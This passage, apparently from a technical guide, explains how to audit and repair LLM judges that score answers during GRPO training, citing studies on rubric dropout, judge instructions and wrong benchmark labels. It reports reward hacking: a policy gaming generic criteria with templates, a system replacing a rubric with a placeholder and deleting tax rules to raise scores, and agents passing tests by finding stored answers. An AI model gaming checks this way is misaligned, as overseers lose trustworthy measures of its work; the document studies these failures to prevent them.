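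A wider spread of scores helps only if it reflects real differences. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so it can turn tiny differences into large advantages. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and so do scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.50. If the 0.01 differences come from randomness in the judge, the policy learns from noise. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training, therefore screens judges for score differences that match the quality differences experts see and that stay stable when the judge scores the same answers again.

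When two candidate judges look similar in an audit, the developer can use each to train a policy in a short run. The panel then compares the two policies on the same prompts without knowing which judge was used for each.

### Repairing a failed judge

If a judge fails the audit, the developer should first pause training, since every further update may reinforce the error. The repair depends on what the panel found.

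| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Panel-graded quality has fallen since an earlier checkpoint | Return to the last checkpoint that passed |
| The judge misapplies clear criteria | Replace the judge, or change its instructions or output format |
| The judge applies the rubric correctly but ranks worse answers higher | Rewrite the criteria |
| The reference answers are wrong | Correct them and retrain on the affected prompts |
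| The policy meets generic criteria with stock phrases or templates | Remove those criteria, or vary which ones count |

#### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can recover much of the lost performance. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy in Yang and colleagues' study peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. A developer who had saved the step-200 checkpoint could have recovered about 21 points without any new training.

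If that version is good enough, training can end there. Resuming with the same judge and rubric will probably lead to the same decline, so the judge or rubric has to be fixed first.

#### Changing the judge or its instructions

Rewriting a judge's instructions is easy but may achieve little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six versions of a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The original matched the reference score for 46.3% of 54 code directories. Four rewrites, with stricter definitions and limits on the score for known defects, matched between 42.6% and 46.3%. The sixth version, which had to explain its reasoning before giving a score, matched 51.9%. That was five more directories than the previous version, so the improvement is uncertain.

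Zhang and colleagues found, by contrast, that judges that gave the verdict before explaining it trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The best order evidently depends on the judge and the task, so a developer has to test it on the judge they plan to use. Zhang and colleagues also found that marking all the criteria in one request, which saves money, made judges less accurate in seven of eight settings.

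A person should read any instructions that an AI model has rewritten. In one of Wahi's early experiments, the model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it gave every directory the default score of 3. Most human scores were close enough to 3 that the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

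#### Rewriting the criteria

Before training resumes, the developer can rescore stored answers with the new rubric. Suppose physicians compared 100 pairs of answers, and the old rubric agreed with them on 55. The new rubric corrects 25 of the wrong rankings but reverses 8 that were right, so it agrees on 72. The 8 new errors deserve as much attention as the 25 corrections, because they may show that the new rubric penalizes something specialists value. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, so the developer should rescore a few earlier checkpoints with the new rubric to keep a continuous record.

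#### Correcting the reference answers

Sometimes the grading is sound but the answer key is wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions whose answers are medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract facts from each clinical note, then calculated the score with scripts.

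The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers from the notes alone, five times each. They generally kept a new answer only if at least four of the five runs agreed, which left 887. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and Gemini marked another 66 questions as having no valid answer. At least 27% of the test labels were therefore probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another, a script counted part of a coma score twice.

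Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most. Their results matched the new answers in 37 cases and the old ones in 10. These figures don't describe the whole set, because the researchers chose the cases for their disagreement. Ye and colleagues also point out that physicians make mistakes, and with only one physician per case, there was no way to find them.

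To measure the effect on training, the researchers trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO. They rewarded one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones.

| Test | Trained on the original answers | Trained on the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases, marked with the new answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

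Both copies had started at 28% on the physicians' cases. The reported 95% interval for the 13.5-point difference, 10.6 to 16.6 points, looks too narrow for 50 cases and probably covers only the variation between checkpoints. The larger test is also flawed, because one of the models was both trained and graded on the new answers. Still, both tests indicate that wrong labels can do lasting harm. A program graded the answers in this experiment, but a reward judge that relies on a wrong reference answer would mislead the policy in the same way.

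Wrong labels can remove correct behaviour. In Wahi's work on contracts, a data error had marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. An AI agent lost credit for correctly reporting the omission. The system revising the agent's instructions then deleted the tax rules to raise the score.

#### Varying the rubric

If a criterion such as "well organised" counts on every prompt at every training step, a policy can learn a template that always satisfies it. Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step. It keeps at least three criteria and uses the same subset for every answer in a group so that their scores remain comparable.

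Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. A template answer gets its lead from one criterion worth 4, and a thorough answer gets it from four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the template's reward is less steady, because its lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the thorough answer's lead has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

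Rates of 30% to 50% worked best. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's scores improved by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. For the largest policy, a rate of 50% raised the medical average from 28.2% to 30.1% and the science average from 50.4% to 57.4%. At a rate of 60%, the medical score fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and random dropout may leave one of them in place. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group removes the requirement half the time, and group dropout gave better results than random dropout in both fields.

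The method slows the decline but doesn't repair the judge. On medical questions, the best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, and the training judge still wrongly credited 37% of the criteria with 50% dropout, compared with 40% without it. The stronger judge was also an AI model, and each condition had only one run. Dropout also raises a safety concern in medicine that the study doesn't test. If the criterion about a safe dose is dropped, an answer with a dangerous dose isn't penalized for it at that step. A developer could exempt such criteria from dropout.

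Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. This averaged 27.0% on medical questions, which was worse than ordinary training. The weighting may have concentrated the reward on criteria the policy was already learning to exploit. The result is another sign that more spread in the scores isn't enough to make a good reward.

### Why a repair needs fresh answers

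Wahi tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched the reference scores for 80% of them. On all 54 directories, it matched only 51.9%. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The labels may explain part of the drop, because engineers had scored the 15 and an AI model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest. But one would expect a large drop from a judge fitted to a small sample.

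The same thing can happen without deliberate tuning. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a judge on the same 50 answers, and each version's true accuracy is 75%. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 86% by chance. The versions usually share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller, but the best score is still too high.

The developer can use the answers that exposed the problem to repair the judge, and the repaired judge should judge them correctly. The auditor has to measure its new error rate on answers that were not used in the repair. The auditor should set these aside before the repair starts and tell the developer only the overall result. Once someone has studied the individual failures in this sample and changed the judge again, the next audit needs a new sample.

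A reserve sample that is too small can't reliably show whether an improvement holds on new cases. On Wahi's largest set, 100 contract cases, revised instructions raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for development and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains are reassuring, though 19 cases are few. On the smaller sets, the reserve contained four to eight cases, so a single case could move the result by 12 to 25 points.

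The panel's labels must also be stored where the policy can't access them, especially if it can open files. Wahi's agents once passed all 47 cases in a set because they had found stored copies of the expected answers, but they passed 68.1% in a clean environment.

After the repair, the first answers from the restarted run will still resemble those from the old checkpoint, so a good audit result on them doesn't show what the policy will learn from the new judge. The developer should schedule the next panel audit sooner than usual and return to the normal interval if the judge passes.

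### What a published audit should disclose

Readers need enough detail to decide which of the claims the audit supports. A published audit should include:

- the exact version of the judge, its instructions, and everything it could see when it graded
- the policy, the checkpoints, and how much training against this judge came before each one
- how the auditor chose the answers, with the number available and the number graded in each stratum
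- the panelists' number, fields, countries and financial ties, who recruited and paid them, and whether the developer could block publication
- what the panelists could see, how long they spent on each answer, and whether they used AI
- how often they agreed, how the auditor settled disagreements, and how many answers nobody could grade
- the counts of wrong credits and wrong rejections, with intervals, and a description of every serious error
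- the limits set before grading began, and any later change to the plan
- every repair made after the audit, and whether fresh answers have tested it

The individual votes should be public too, unless they would reveal confidential prompts or a panelist's identity. If the developer plans to reuse the answers, publication can wait until the run ends.

The statement of results can be short, as in this invented example: "At step 450, the judge overrated 9.5% of answers (95% interval 5.9% to 13.1%). The physicians found no dangerous doses in a separate random sample of 300 answers, so the true rate could still be as high as 1%. We had no obstetrician and excluded questions about pregnancy. We have since rewritten the dosing criteria but have not yet audited the new version. We have not tested the model with patients."
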